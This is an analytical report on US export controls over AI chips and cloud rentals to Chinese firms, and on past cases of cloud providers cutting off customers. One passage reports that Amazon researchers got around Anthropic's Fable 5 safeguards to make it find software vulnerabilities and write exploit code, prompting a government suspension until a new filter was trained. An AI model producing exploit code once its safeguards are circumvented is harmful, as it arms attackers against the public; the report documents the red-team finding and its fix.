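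CNBC reported a separate, stricter condition. Two people familiar with the matter said that companies selling Nvidia's chips had told neoclouds they would supply nothing if any of the capacity would go to Chinese companies. Nvidia did not immediately respond to CNBC's questions. The sellers may have found a total ban easier to check than a percentage. A mistake was also riskier for them because the new US rule had taken effect a week earlier. Nvidia told manufacturers to stop shipping AI servers to four Southeast Asian countries while it worked out how to comply.

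These limits are separate from the 50% limit in the US licensing policy for the H200, which applies to Nvidia's direct sales to China.

The US government had not publicly required Nvidia to impose its limit. When AFP asked about the *Financial Times* report, Nvidia neither confirmed nor denied it, but defended building American infrastructure around the world. Nvidia probably wanted to head off stricter regulation or prepare for a rule it knew was coming. The limit costs Nvidia less during a shortage because it can sell the chips to other customers. It hurts Chinese developers more because they had few other legal ways to get the newest chips. *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* (Downing, 2026) put the black-market price of a B300 rack at $2.8 million.

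### Putting American buyers first by law

Some members of Congress have tried to set the order in which Nvidia serves its customers. The GAIN AI Act, introduced in 2025 by Republican Senator Jim Banks with support from Democratic Senator Elizabeth Warren, would have given American buyers first claim on advanced AI chips. Before exporting these chips to China or another country under a US arms embargo, a company would have had to certify that American buyers had the chance to buy them first and that it had no backlog of American orders. The Senate included the measure in its version of the annual defense bill that October.

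Microsoft, Amazon and the AI developer Anthropic supported the bill. All three needed more chips, so they stood to gain from priority over Chinese buyers. Nvidia said that it never deprived American customers to serve the rest of the world, and that the bill would restrict competition to solve a problem that did not exist. The White House also opposed the bill, and congressional leaders left it out of the final defense bill in December 2025. Days later, Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to China.

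Nvidia's objection was reasonable for the H20, which it had already made in large numbers and which few Americans wanted. It is weaker for the H200, which needs the same kinds of scarce memory and packaging as the chips Nvidia sells at home. If supply is limiting Nvidia's growth, as Kress said in August 2026, making more chips for China will probably leave another customer waiting.

The bill had other weaknesses. Because Nvidia charges less than buyers would pay, first claim on its chips is valuable, and American companies might have placed orders they did not need. Nvidia would also have had to show that it had no backlog when it had one for almost everything, so a strict reading could have turned the priority rule into an export ban. And because the bill gave priority to American buyers rather than American users, a cloud company could have bought the chips first and then rented them to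 a Chinese company, which was still largely legal.

BIS adopted a milder version of the idea in January 2026, when it required H200 exporters to certify that American customers had enough supply. Nvidia still sold licensed chips to China during the shortage. BIS therefore seems to ask only whether Americans can get enough H200s, an older model, rather than all the AI chips they want.

During a declared crisis, the European Union's Chips Act of 2023 lets the European Commission make certain chip factories fill orders for critical sectors first. This power would do little in a shortage of AI chips, because Europe makes none of the leading ones.

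### How to recognize a disguised refusal

A cloud company that tells a customer it has no GPUs left may have run out, or it may not want that customer. The customer usually cannot check, because cloud companies keep the number of GPUs in each region secret. Outsiders can learn more by comparing how the company treats different customers.

Researchers test landlords for discrimination by sending them pairs of similar applicants, and the same method would work for cloud companies. Two companies of similar size and credit, but from different countries, could request the same chips in the same region for the same period. If the cloud company repeatedly serves one and turns the other away, lack of capacity is a poor explanation. A single pair would prove little, because another customer may have taken the last GPUs between the two requests.

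The order of deliveries is also informative, but harder to observe. A seller that fills a later order first may be passing over the earlier customer deliberately, or that customer's data center may not be ready. Jonathan Ross, then head of Groq, a chip startup competing with Nvidia, told *The Wall Street Journal* in 2024 that Nvidia's customers feared slower deliveries if Nvidia learned they were talking to its rivals, but he named no customers. To test his claim, an investigator would need the date of each order, the promised delivery date and evidence of when each data center was ready. Nvidia's new customer lists and construction deadlines will create more of these records, but only a court or regulator could make Nvidia hand them over.

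In most markets, a seller that refuses a much higher price probably has nothing left to sell or does not want the buyer. Offering more money is a weaker test with Nvidia and the hyperscalers, which deliberately keep prices below what buyers would pay and so may turn down a higher offer from anyone. The test works better with resellers and in short-term rental markets, where prices move with demand and sellers normally take the best offer.

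The most revealing evidence may come only if the shortage ends when a political dispute does. An outsider can then check whether other customers also got more chips. New supply may explain the change if they did, but politics is more likely if only the customer in the dispute did. The licences for G42 and Humain in November 2025 fit the second pattern, since the Commerce Department approved both hours after a Saudi state visit, but the government itself had caused that delay.

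### Gazprom's turbines

Russia's state gas company, Gazprom, is the best-known recent example of a supplier giving technical reasons for a political cut in supply. Its Nord Stream 1 pipeline to Germany could carry about 167 million cubic meters a day. In June 2022, four months after Russia invaded Ukraine, Gazprom cut the flow to 67 million, or 40% of capacity. It blamed the late return of a turbine, which Siemens Energy had sent to Canada for repair and sanctions had held up there. In July Gazprom cut the flow to 20%, citing maintenance on another turbine. On September 2 it stopped deliveries, saying it had found an oil leak.

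The first explanation was partly true, because Canadian sanctions had delayed the turbine. But Canada granted an exemption in July, and the turbine reached Germany. Chancellor Olaf Scholz posed beside it in August and said Gazprom only had to take delivery. Gazprom refused, saying the paperwork was inadequate. When Gazprom later reported the oil leak, Siemens Energy replied that such leaks did not normally require a shutdown and that engineers could seal them on site.

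Gazprom's treatment of other customers was also hard to reconcile with a purely technical problem. In August it began sending Hungary, whose government had opposed some of the sanctions, more gas than its contract required, through a different pipeline. It did not replace Germany's lost gas by sending more through Ukraine, although the route still in use there had spare capacity. European gas prices had by then risen to several times their early June level, so Gazprom was giving up very profitable sales, though the high prices also partly offset the lost volume. On September 5, Kremlin spokesman Dmitry Peskov blamed the sanctions for the stoppage and indicated that full deliveries would not resume until Western countries lifted them.

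The German company Uniper took its supplier Gazprom to arbitration. In 2024 the tribunal awarded Uniper more than €13 billion for gas that Gazprom had failed to deliver since mid-2022.

The turbine case suggests another way to test a compute seller's explanation, by seeing whether it accepts a solution to the problem it describes. A customer told that a region is full could offer to use another region, accept older chips or wait until a fixed date. If the cloud company rejects every alternative without giving a reason, it probably has some other objection.

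A false shortage of compute would be harder to expose than one of gas. Pipeline operators publish daily flows, and Gazprom's contracts specified how much it had to deliver. Nobody outside a cloud company can see how many of its GPUs are idle, and a customer without a reservation has no contractual right to any of them.

There appears to be no publicly documented case of a chipmaker or cloud company falsely claiming a shortage on behalf of a government. Such a claim would be hard to detect, so the lack of cases is only weak evidence that it has never happened. But it is probably rare, because Washington can openly forbid a sale, and a company can defend itself to an angry customer more easily by citing the law than by inventing an excuse. Listed companies also describe their capacity to investors, who could sue over a lie. A false shortage would be most useful to a government that wanted to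 pressure an ally without admitting it.

Nvidia's limit on Chinese customers is the closest thing to a hidden refusal in the public record, because Nvidia gave the instructions orally and would not confirm them. But it told the neoclouds that the limit was based on their customers' nationality, and did not blame a shortage.

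## Chinese companies' rented chips in Southeast Asia and the November 2026 US rule

Nvidia began limiting its cloud customers' Chinese business after renting became one of the main ways Chinese companies used chips they could not buy. A developer in Shanghai can send data and code to a data center in Indonesia, train a model on Nvidia's newest GPUs and download it, while the GPUs stay in Indonesia.

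Since November 19, BIS has required a licence for chips used in data centers abroad that supply Chinese companies with more than a set amount of computing power. Data centers that already had such customers have until February 17, 2027 to get the licence. The first weeks are therefore better evidence of how suppliers and lenders react to the rule than of what Chinese developers do once they lose access to the chips.

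### The rentals

In November 2025, *The Wall Street Journal* reported that INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up, was using about 2,300 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips in an Indonesian data center. By the newspaper's account, Nvidia sold the chips to Aivres, a Californian server maker partly owned by a Chinese company on the Entity List. Aivres then sold servers containing the chips to the Indonesian telecoms company Indosat, which rented them to INF Tech. Tan (2026) writes in *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute* that INF Tech used the chips to train AI systems for finance and science, and that such arrangements were legal.

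Tencent signed a much larger contract in December 2025, agreeing to pay $1.2 billion to use 15,000 B200s through a Japanese cloud provider, which the *Financial Times* identified as Datasection. Alibaba and ByteDance seem to have trained their most advanced models mainly on Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia, according to Tan. A company called Speedmatrix ran some of the chips Alibaba used at a data center in Johor, Malaysia, owned by the Malaysian group YTL, according to a *New York Times* report cited in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026).

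Much of the new capacity in Southeast Asia was meant for Chinese customers, who had reserved it under five- to seven-year contracts. These contracts helped the region's cloud companies borrow money for chips and buildings, so a rule against Chinese customers also threatened the lenders.

Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company and Nvidia partner, made American officials more suspicious of chip rentals. It legally rented computing power to Chinese companies, but *Nvidia halts server shipments to four South-east Asian countries, including Singapore* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that it has also come under scrutiny for possibly diverting chips to China, which would be illegal. A former Megaspeed executive reportedly helped to arrange $12 billion in deals with Nvidia (Johnson, 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*), five times what Nvidia earned from licensed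 sales to China in its best quarter of H200 sales. Nvidia said in October 2025 that its own inquiry had found no reason to believe that Megaspeed had diverted chips.

Renting and smuggling are hard for outsiders to tell apart because both can begin with a large order from a little-known cloud company. An inspector who finds the GPUs in Johor can rule out smuggling but will not learn who is using them.

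### Why the rentals were legal

BIS decided in January 2009 that supplying computing capacity over a network was outside its export regulations, and confirmed this in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). An export meant sending someone goods, software or technology, and a customer who ran a program on a remote server without being able to download it received none of these. BIS kept this position after 2022, although by then rented GPUs could train the kind of models its chip controls were meant to hold back.

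US licence requirements for advanced chips apply to companies headquartered in China even when they buy for their own data centers in other countries. The Commerce Department created some doubt about this in May 2025 when it announced that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule. About a year later it said it would enforce the requirement after all, as NTD's *US Takes Step to Halt Nvidia AI Chip Shipments to Chinese Firms* reports. The department did not tell data centers to stop using chips they already had. A Chinese company that wanted GPUs in Malaysia was therefore safer renting them from a Malaysian company than buying them through a subsidiary.

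Chinese companies could also rent from data centers inside the United States. BIS has little power over these data centers, because selling chips to a company operating in the United States is not an export, even if the company has a foreign parent. Tan thinks Chinese companies probably do rent there, but prefer other countries because the US government can collect intelligence more easily at home.

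The Remote Access Security Act would cover both kinds of rental by redefining exports to include remote access to compute. The House of Representatives passed a first version in 2024, but it stalled in the Senate. The House had passed a revised version by May 2026. The act would allow BIS to require licences for rentals and to punish cloud companies, American or foreign, that did not comply, but it would not itself forbid any rental. Cloud companies would have to check that each buyer and end user was either unrestricted or licensed.

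The bill's sponsor, Republican Representative Mike Lawler, calls cloud rentals the "weakest link" in the export controls. Supporters consider it inconsistent to forbid the sale of a chip while allowing the same company to rent it. Renting is nearly equivalent to buying for training a model, since the customer can download the trained model. But autonomous weapons and systems that make battlefield decisions need chips on site, as Tan points out. A supplier can also cut off a rented chip, but not one it has sold. The consistency argument is therefore a good reason to control large training clusters, but a weaker reason to control every rental.

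Opponents reply that the rentals are a source of intelligence. American law lets the government collect information about foreigners abroad from American cloud companies, which can technically observe what their customers run, though they generally say they don't. This is a better objection to the act than to the BIS rule, which mostly affects foreign data centers, where American agencies see least, and doesn't restrict American ones. If the rule leads some Chinese developers to move their work to the United States, the agencies may learn more. Nothing reported in the rule's first weeks supports or weakens this argument, and any such evidence would probably be secret.

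### What the November rule requires

BIS released the rule in mid-November 2026, and it took effect on November 19. The US government had been publicly considering such limits since at least August, according to *US weighs limits on China's access to chips in overseas data centers* (Wang, 2026). Cloud companies therefore had only days to read the rule before it took effect, though they could have expected one for months. BIS is accepting comments until January 19, 2027.

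*BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026) attributes the rule's text to the Treasury Department and the National Security Council. BIS, which has to grant the licences, therefore had to explain requirements it had not drafted, which may have contributed to the confusion that followed.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) gives the official reason for the rule: rented compute can train and run models that support military and intelligence work, such as weapons development and cyber-espionage. The rule controls chips according to how a data center will use them, rather than treating computing time itself as an export. Anyone who sends an advanced AI chip to a data center abroad, or transfers one within a foreign country, needs a licence if they know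 the data center will supply a "significant" volume of compute to Chinese companies. The threshold is a combined TPP of 12,000,000.

The requirement covers any customer with its headquarters or ultimate parent company in China (including Macau) or another country under a US arms embargo. A Chinese developer therefore cannot avoid it by renting through a subsidiary in Singapore. BIS will consider each application individually, without a presumption of denial.

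The law firm Morrison Foerster describes several provisions that make the threshold harder to avoid. An operator has to count "linked data centers" together, meaning sites networked to share resources, balance workloads and copy data as a single system. The firm advises companies with several sites to consider separating the compute they rent to Chinese customers from the rest. US controls often don't cover foreign-made products with only a small share of American content, but this rule has no such minimum, so building the chips into a foreign server doesn't exempt them.

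The rule also applies to later changes of use. Suppose a Malaysian cloud company buys 1,000 B200s for local banks and, two years later, rents 500 of them to Alibaba. Under the old rules it could do so freely, because the export was already complete. Now it needs a licence first, even though it did not export the chips itself.

Data centers that were already supplying Chinese customers above the threshold must obtain a licence, not just apply for one, within 90 days of November 19 or "face future export restrictions". BIS can take longer than 90 days to decide, so even an operator that applied on the first day could reach the deadline without an answer. The threatened penalty applies to new chips, not existing ones, so it is serious for a company that plans to keep buying from Nvidia but much less so for one content to run its current GPUs until they wear out.

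Under a second requirement, advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil now need a licence regardless of who will use them, because BIS considers the risk of diversion there higher than normal. The commerce secretary can add more countries. Companies headquartered in the United States, or with an American parent, are exempt if the exporter meets reporting requirements. The exporter must report monthly, according to *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026).

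Amazon can therefore keep adding chips to a data center in Johor while a Malaysian competitor waits for a licence. The AI Diffusion Rule's quotas would have favored American cloud companies in much the same way. But the exemption applies only to the five-country requirement, so an American company that rents large amounts of compute to ByteDance in Malaysia is still subject to the rule on Chinese customers.

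Morrison Foerster also considers some of the rule's statements about the legality of earlier rentals open to challenge. These statements affect the risk that BIS will penalize cloud companies for deals that looked lawful at the time.

### The threshold in chips

Nvidia's specifications for its eight-GPU B200 servers imply a TPP of about 36,000 per chip, slightly below the 40,000 of the fastest version. The threshold in B200s is therefore:

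12,000,000 ÷ 36,000 ≈ 333

That is 42 servers. Reaching the same total takes about 758 H100s, but only 200 of the newer GB300s. Those 200 fit into three racks and draw about 360 kilowatts, not counting cooling. A single customer can therefore cross the threshold with roughly one ten-thousandth of the data center capacity Malaysia expected to have in 2027.

| Cluster | Chips | Combined TPP | Multiple of the threshold |
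|---|---|---|---|
| INF Tech in Indonesia | About 2,300 Blackwell chips | 83 million | 7 |
| Tencent through a Japanese provider | 15,000 B200s | 540 million | 45 |
| DeepSeek's V3 model, for comparison | 2,048 H800s | 32 million | 2.7 |

(The first row counts each Blackwell chip as a B200 at 36,000.)

Skeptics of cloud controls have questioned whether individual rentals are large enough to matter. Tan reports the argument that INF Tech's chips could adapt an existing frontier model but were orders of magnitude too few to train a new one. That is fair if they are compared with the largest American training runs. But DeepSeek trained V3, a model close to the American frontier, on a cluster with less than half of INF Tech's computing power. Tencent's contract is far too large for this objection to apply.

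A TPP limit restricts how fast a customer can compute but doesn't cap the total amount of computation. DeepSeek reported that training V3 took about 2.8 million GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is one GPU used for one hour). On 758 H800s, which is at the threshold, the same work would take about five months instead of two. A patient developer could still train a model of that size on rented chips without triggering the rule, though it would be well behind its competitors by the time it finished.

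A customer might also split its order. INF Tech could spread its 2,300 chips over seven unconnected data centers, each just under the threshold. Training one large model that way would be hard because the chips have to exchange results constantly, and a network that let the seven sites work together might make them count as linked data centers. Splitting works much better for running a finished model, since each site can answer different users with its own copy. The rule will therefore probably restrict training large models more than running them.

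### Checking who the customer is

The rule relies on cloud companies and chip sellers to find out who is behind each order, including indirect owners. Under US export regulations, a company "knows" a fact if it is aware of a high probability that the fact is true, so it cannot protect itself by asking no questions. Tan points out that a determined customer can use anonymous shell companies, disguise its location or divide its work among several clouds. BIS struggles to enforce even its hardware controls, so most of the checking falls to the cloud companies.

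Some of the rule isn't new. The H200 licence terms published in the Federal Register in January 2026 already require the Chinese buyer to screen remote users. A buyer that has applied for a licence expects such conditions, but the new rule also affects cloud companies that had never dealt with BIS.

The rule's exemption for commercial recommendation systems, such as those that choose videos for social media users, adds to the difficulty. BIS exempted these systems because it does not consider them the same threat. This could spare part of ByteDance's business, but a customer can use the same GPUs to recommend videos and train a language model on the same day. To rely on the exemption, a cloud company would have to trust its customer's description or monitor what the customer runs, and cloud companies have generally promised not to monitor this.

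Refusing every Chinese customer is much simpler. A distributor that earns 5% on a $10 million order makes $500,000. US law allows a civil penalty of up to twice the transaction's value, or $20 million here. If the distributor sees more than a 2.5% chance of paying that penalty, it expects to lose money on the sale (0.025 × $20 million = $500,000). The risk can easily seem that high when the distributor has to judge who indirectly owns its customer's customer.

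This probably helps to explain why some sellers, as CNBC reported, refused to supply neoclouds with any Chinese customers. The rule would have let those neoclouds rent the equivalent of about 333 B200s to Chinese customers without a licence, and more with one. Evidence from the first weeks best supports the objection that checking customers is a burden. The rule is written to target large clusters, but it has also begun to exclude small Chinese customers, who were never above the threshold.

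### Halted shipments and suspended loans

Within a week of the rule taking effect, Nvidia told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping servers to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia. Dell and Supermicro told buyers there about the halt, according to *Financial Times* reporting summarized in TechSpot's *Nvidia reportedly blocks AI server shipments to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia* (2026). It was unclear whether the halt was temporary, according to *The Straits Times*.

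The halt was not necessarily overcautious. Nvidia now needs a licence to ship to a Malaysian cloud company, and it could hardly have obtained one in a week. Holding back servers meant for exempt American companies as well would go further than the rule requires, but it is unclear whether Nvidia did so. Nvidia had strong commercial reasons to resume shipments. Its Singapore subsidiary booked $104 billion of revenue in 2025, although this included some sales to Taiwan and China.

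Cloud companies complained that they did not know how to comply. An executive at one told the *Financial Times* that nobody knew how to apply for the licence while the 90 days were running out, and described "sheer chaos in the region". The complaint is plausible because the rule took effect so soon after it was published, though executives have an interest in complaining about regulation.

Lenders also reacted before the deadline. Aolani, a Singapore cloud company, had planned to lease advanced computing power to ByteDance. Some of the bankers who had agreed to finance the project stopped issuing about $500 million of credit, and TechSpot reports that ByteDance might drop the project. BIS had not refused Aolani a licence, but because it might, lenders expecting several years of rent from ByteDance could no longer count on any of it after February.

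Owners of existing chips also acted early, selling B300s and looking for American customers, and rental prices fell slightly. The rule slightly eased the shortage for buyers elsewhere, since the chips it withheld from Chinese companies were still available to others.

Host governments have little room to resist. BIS has said it will watch for countries that tolerate evasion, and could respond with import restrictions, stricter chip licensing or a lower standing in the US export control system, or by adding the companies involved to the Entity List. Malaysia, which stands to lose much Chinese business, planned to alert its data centers about companies blacklisted by the United States, according to The Business Times. In July 2025, it had already required companies to give notice before re-exporting American AI chips. Malaysia has cooperated so far, which weakens the prediction that cloud controls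 would cause serious diplomatic trouble. But that prediction mainly concerns the longer term, and Malaysia may object more once contracts end and half-finished data centers stand empty.

### Moonshot and Z.AI

Moonshot AI, the Beijing company that develops the Kimi models, usually releases a major model every six months. It expects the interval to grow to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing power, people familiar with the matter told Reuters, as The Business Times reports. If the time between releases depended only on computing power, a doubling would imply that about half of Moonshot's computing power is abroad. This estimate is crude because preparing data and testing ideas also take time.

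The forecast is for a complete loss of access, which the rule does not impose. Moonshot could still rent below the threshold, use a provider that obtains a licence or try to rent from a data center in the United States. The forecast's sources were also anonymous, and Moonshot may want the US or Chinese government to believe it is in trouble.

Moonshot, however, was short of compute well before the rule. It stopped accepting new Kimi K3 subscriptions in July 2026 because demand had outgrown its capacity (Shen, 2026, *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 faces GPU crunch amid US-China tech rivalry*). In early November it was reportedly looking for Nvidia chips at European neoclouds (Hess, 2026, *Moonshot AI reportedly seeking access to Nvidia GPUs through European neoclouds*). Europe is not among the five countries, but the rule on Chinese customers applies worldwide, so a European provider would now face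 the same threshold. Because Moonshot was already turning customers away, it has little spare computing power to make up for a further loss.

The evidence from Z.AI, another Chinese developer, is more mixed. It missed its planned November release of GLM-5.5, its next flagship model, partly because OpenAI and Anthropic had become better at preventing distillation, in which a developer trains its model on the answers of a more capable one. The delay began before the new rule, so the rule cannot have caused it, but it could push the release from the end of 2026 into the first quarter of 2027 or later.

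Z.AI has meanwhile released GLM-5.4, which has 750 billion parameters. The company says a new design lets GLM-5.4 match models three or four times its size. GLM-5.5 was to have about 3 trillion parameters. If Z.AI's claim is true, better design can replace some of the missing compute, as it did for DeepSeek. But a developer with more chips can adopt the same improvements and still train a larger model.

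Chinese companies also lost their licensed H200 shipments at almost the same time, so if Moonshot's next model is late, it will be hard to tell how much of the delay the rental rule caused.

### Bargaining power and Chinese suppliers

Some analysts wanted Washington to keep cloud controls in reserve. As Tan describes their argument, the government could impose such controls quickly if Chinese AI became more threatening, but it "can pull this lever only once", so using the controls early would give up that option for a modest gain.

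The claim is too strong if taken literally. BIS can grant licences generously, stop granting them and start again, as it did with the H20 in 2025. But it cannot easily restore the confidence of the people who pay for data centers. If Washington relaxed the rule in a deal with Beijing next spring, Aolani's lenders would still know that it could return within days. The suspended credit therefore supports the weaker claim that the rule can be lifted and reimposed, but that each use leaves less Chinese business in the region for the next one to threaten.

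Supporters expect the rule to strengthen American bargaining power instead. While Chinese companies could rent Blackwell chips abroad, Beijing could more easily turn away the weaker H200. Ending those rentals should make American chip licences more valuable in negotiations. The first weeks cannot confirm this, because existing rentals may continue until February and Nvidia is not shipping H200s anyway. Beijing's treatment of the chips reportedly stuck in Hong Kong will be a better test. If Beijing admits them in large numbers after the deadline, the rule will probably have increased American leverage.

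China could also retaliate with rare-earth controls, as it did after BIS extended the Entity List to subsidiaries in September 2025. But that rule threatened thousands of companies, while the rental rule mainly affects a few large developers, so Beijing may not consider it worth the same response.

The rule could push data centers toward Chinese chips if enough of them are available. Southeast Asian operators might prefer a supplier that does not ask about their customers, and Tan warns that American technical standards could lose ground in the region along with American chips. In the first weeks, however, operators with empty capacity sought American customers for their Nvidia servers. Huawei's output is already sold, so an operator in Johor that loses its Chinese tenants in February will have few Chinese chips to buy.

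## Cloud services cut off from existing customers

The November 2026 rule threatens cloud companies' supply of new chips, but it does not order them to disconnect their existing Chinese customers. In other disputes, cloud companies have disconnected existing customers, sometimes without warning. In 2024 and 2025 Microsoft cut off Russian companies, an Indian oil refiner and an Israeli military unit, and the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court (ICC) lost his Microsoft email account. Only the Israeli case is known to have involved AI services. The others involved email, office software and general cloud services, so they show only that customers can be cut off. There is still little direct evidence of how an AI developer would cope with suddenly losing its GPUs.

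### How a provider disconnects a customer

A cloud customer signs in through the provider's identity system, which issues a temporary pass that every other service checks before carrying out a command. If the provider disables the account, the customer gets no new passes, and the old ones typically expire within an hour or two. The provider can also suspend the whole subscription, which shuts down the customer's virtual machines, including any with GPUs. Any training run on those machines would stop, and the customer would lose the partly trained model unless it had saved a copy elsewhere.

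Cloud companies also encrypt stored data and often hold the keys. If a company disables a key, the data becomes unreadable at once, even though the disks are intact. Some customers keep the keys themselves, which stops the company from reading their data but not from closing their account.

Software on a customer's own servers is harder to stop. The provider can withhold updates and support, leaving security flaws open and faults harder to fix, but the software may keep running for months or years. Some products, however, need regular contact with the provider. The standard version of Azure Local, which runs Microsoft's cloud software in a customer's own building, has to connect to Microsoft at least once every 30 days, or the customer cannot create new virtual machines.

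### Russian companies

Microsoft suspended new sales in Russia in March 2022, soon after Russia invaded Ukraine. Amazon stopped accepting new cloud customers from Russia and Belarus, but existing customers kept their service, according to Silicon Republic's *AWS is no longer accepting new customers in Russia and Belarus* (2022). Amazon pointed out that it had no data centers or offices in Russia, so its Russian customers were already using computers in other countries.

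Existing corporate customers lost access two years later, under EU law. In December 2023 the EU's twelfth sanctions package prohibited companies from supplying business-management and design software, including cloud versions, to companies registered in Russia. Data Center Dynamics' *Microsoft suspends access to cloud services for Russian companies* describes a letter in which Microsoft told customers they would lose the products and any data stored in them after March 20, 2024. SC Media's *Microsoft reportedly ending cloud service access in Russia* lists Microsoft's Azure cloud platform, database services and file-storage services among the affected products.

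Microsoft then postponed the deadline, at first to the end of March. The shutdowns began in July, and individual customers were exempt, according to The Moscow Times' *Microsoft Blocks Russian Corporate Clients From Cloud Services, Vendor Says* (2024). Most of these details come from Softline, a Russian distributor of Microsoft products that also sold replacements and so had reason to stress the urgency. Several other Russian technology companies confirmed the planned cutoff, according to The Record's *Russians will no longer be able to access Microsoft cloud services*.

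EU sanctions apply to companies incorporated in the EU, and Microsoft does much of its business outside the Americas through an Irish subsidiary. The United States announced a similar ban on cloud services in June 2024, but the ban did not take effect until September, after Microsoft had begun its shutdowns.

Russian companies had about seven months between the EU's decision and the first shutdowns, enough time for many to save their data and move to Russian providers. There is no report that Microsoft has restored the service. Azure rents out GPUs, but nothing published about the cutoff mentions AI computing, and the United States had controlled exports of advanced AI chips to Russia since 2022.

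### Nayara Energy

Nayara Energy runs one of India's largest oil refineries. The Russian state oil company Rosneft owns 49% of it, and the EU sanctioned Nayara on July 18, 2025. Four days later Microsoft suspended the email and Teams accounts of Nayara's employees. Nayara said it had received no notice, and that neither American nor Indian law required the suspension. It also complained of losing access to its own data and to software it had paid for.

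Nayara sued Microsoft in the Delhi High Court on July 28 and moved its email to Rediff, an Indian provider. Microsoft had restored the accounts by July 30, before the court ruled. The EU sanctions were still in force, so Microsoft had probably decided that they did not require the cutoff, or that continuing it carried more legal and commercial risk in India. Microsoft said only that it was talking with the EU about continuing service.

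The provider in this case complied with sanctions more strictly than it apparently had to, much as some sellers of Nvidia chips have refused to supply neoclouds that have any Chinese customers. The case did not involve AI compute.

### The Israeli military unit

In August 2025 *The Guardian* and two Israeli news organizations reported that Unit 8200, Israel's military surveillance agency, was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's Azure cloud service, in a data center in the Netherlands. Microsoft opened an investigation. On September 25 its president, Brad Smith, announced that the company had disabled cloud storage and AI services used by a unit of Israel's Ministry of Defense.

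Microsoft acted without a government order, relying on its own terms of service, which forbid using its technology for mass surveillance of civilians. It said it had examined its business records, not the customer's data. It continued to provide the ministry with other services, including cybersecurity, and has not announced restoring the ones it disabled.

Microsoft's AI services run on its own processors, so the unit lost some AI compute, though the amount is not public. The practical effect was probably small. *The Guardian* reported that the unit had moved as much as 8,000 terabytes of data out of the Netherlands within days of the first article and planned to use Amazon's cloud instead.

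This case also shows how much advance notice can matter. Moving 8,000 terabytes in a week requires a constant transfer rate of about 106 gigabits per second. A customer with an ordinary one-gigabit line would need two years. Customers with large amounts of data therefore need either a very fast connection or a second copy made before the dispute begins.

### The ICC prosecutor's email

President Trump imposed sanctions on the ICC's chief prosecutor, Karim Khan, in February 2025, after the court issued an arrest warrant for Israel's prime minister. The sanctions forbid Americans and American companies to provide him with services. In May the Associated Press reported, citing court staff, that Microsoft had cancelled Khan's email address and that he had switched to Proton Mail, a Swiss provider.

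Microsoft replied that it had never stopped or suspended its services to the ICC, and that it had been in contact with the court throughout the process that led to the "disconnection" of the sanctioned official. These statements are compatible with the report, since Khan could have lost his account while the court kept its service. They do not establish whether Microsoft or the court disabled the account, or how much notice he had. There is no report that he got it back.

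When the US government sanctioned four ICC judges that June, Microsoft left their accounts open, according to *The New York Times*. The difference suggests that providers have some discretion in applying sanctions, at least to email. The ICC nevertheless decided later in 2025 to replace Microsoft's office software with a German open-source product. The loss of one email account had persuaded it to switch, even though the court itself had never been cut off.

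### The directive on Anthropic's models

In June 2026 the US government withheld an AI model but did not restrict access to computers. Anthropic had released two versions of the model on June 9. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer and was for a small group of approved organizations working on cyberdefense. Amazon Web Services (AWS) offered Fable 5 from data centers in Virginia and Stockholm, according to Channy (2026), an AWS blog post. AWS (2026) advertised "regional data residency" as a feature of the service.

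At 5:21 p.m. Washington time on June 12, Anthropic received a letter signed by Commerce Secretary Lutnick. The letter required a licence before any foreign national could use either model, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026) reports that the company had 90 minutes. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality that quickly, so it disabled both models for everyone. It also asked AWS to revoke access "for all users in all regions", according to the AWS notice reproduced in IsDown's *Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Access* (2026). Anthropic's older models remained available.

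Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards and used it to make the model identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code to exploit one. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, said the method could produce a working cyberweapon and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) called the finding narrow and said other public models could discover the same flaws.

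The government used an "is informed" letter, which takes effect at once and without public comment. It had used the same kind of letter to stop Nvidia's A100 sales to China in 2022, but according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), it had never before treated access to an AI model as an export. The government cited its power to control emerging technologies and a rule against supplying foreign military intelligence. The law firm finds no precedent for using these powers against every foreign person, regardless of country. A customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the directive. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) considers the legal theory plausible but points out that using American software online has not traditionally counted as an export. BIS did not use the same theory for its November rule.

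Access returned in stages. On June 26 the government let some American organizations that run critical infrastructure use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on both models on June 30, after Anthropic trained a new filter that blocked the reported method in over 99% of cases, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Fable 5 came back worldwide on Anthropic's own services on July 1, 19 days after the cutoff. A Japanese company tested it on Amazon's cloud that day, as described in Classmethod's *Testing the Resumed "Claude Fable 5" on Amazon Bedrock* (2026).

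| Customer | Who decided, and on what ground | Notice | What stopped | Restored | AI compute involved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russian companies, 2024 | The EU, through sanctions | Three months at first, about seven in practice | Azure, database and office services | Not reported | Not reported |
| Nayara Energy, 2025 | Microsoft, citing EU sanctions | None, according to Nayara | Email and Teams | After eight days | No |
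| Israeli military unit, 2025 | Microsoft, under its terms of service | Seven weeks of public controversy | Cloud storage and AI services | Not reported | Yes, amount unknown |
| ICC prosecutor, 2025 | Disputed; American sanctions | Unclear | One email account | Not reported | No |
| Users of Fable 5, 2026 | The US government, through export controls | None | One AI model | After 19 days | No, GPUs stayed available |

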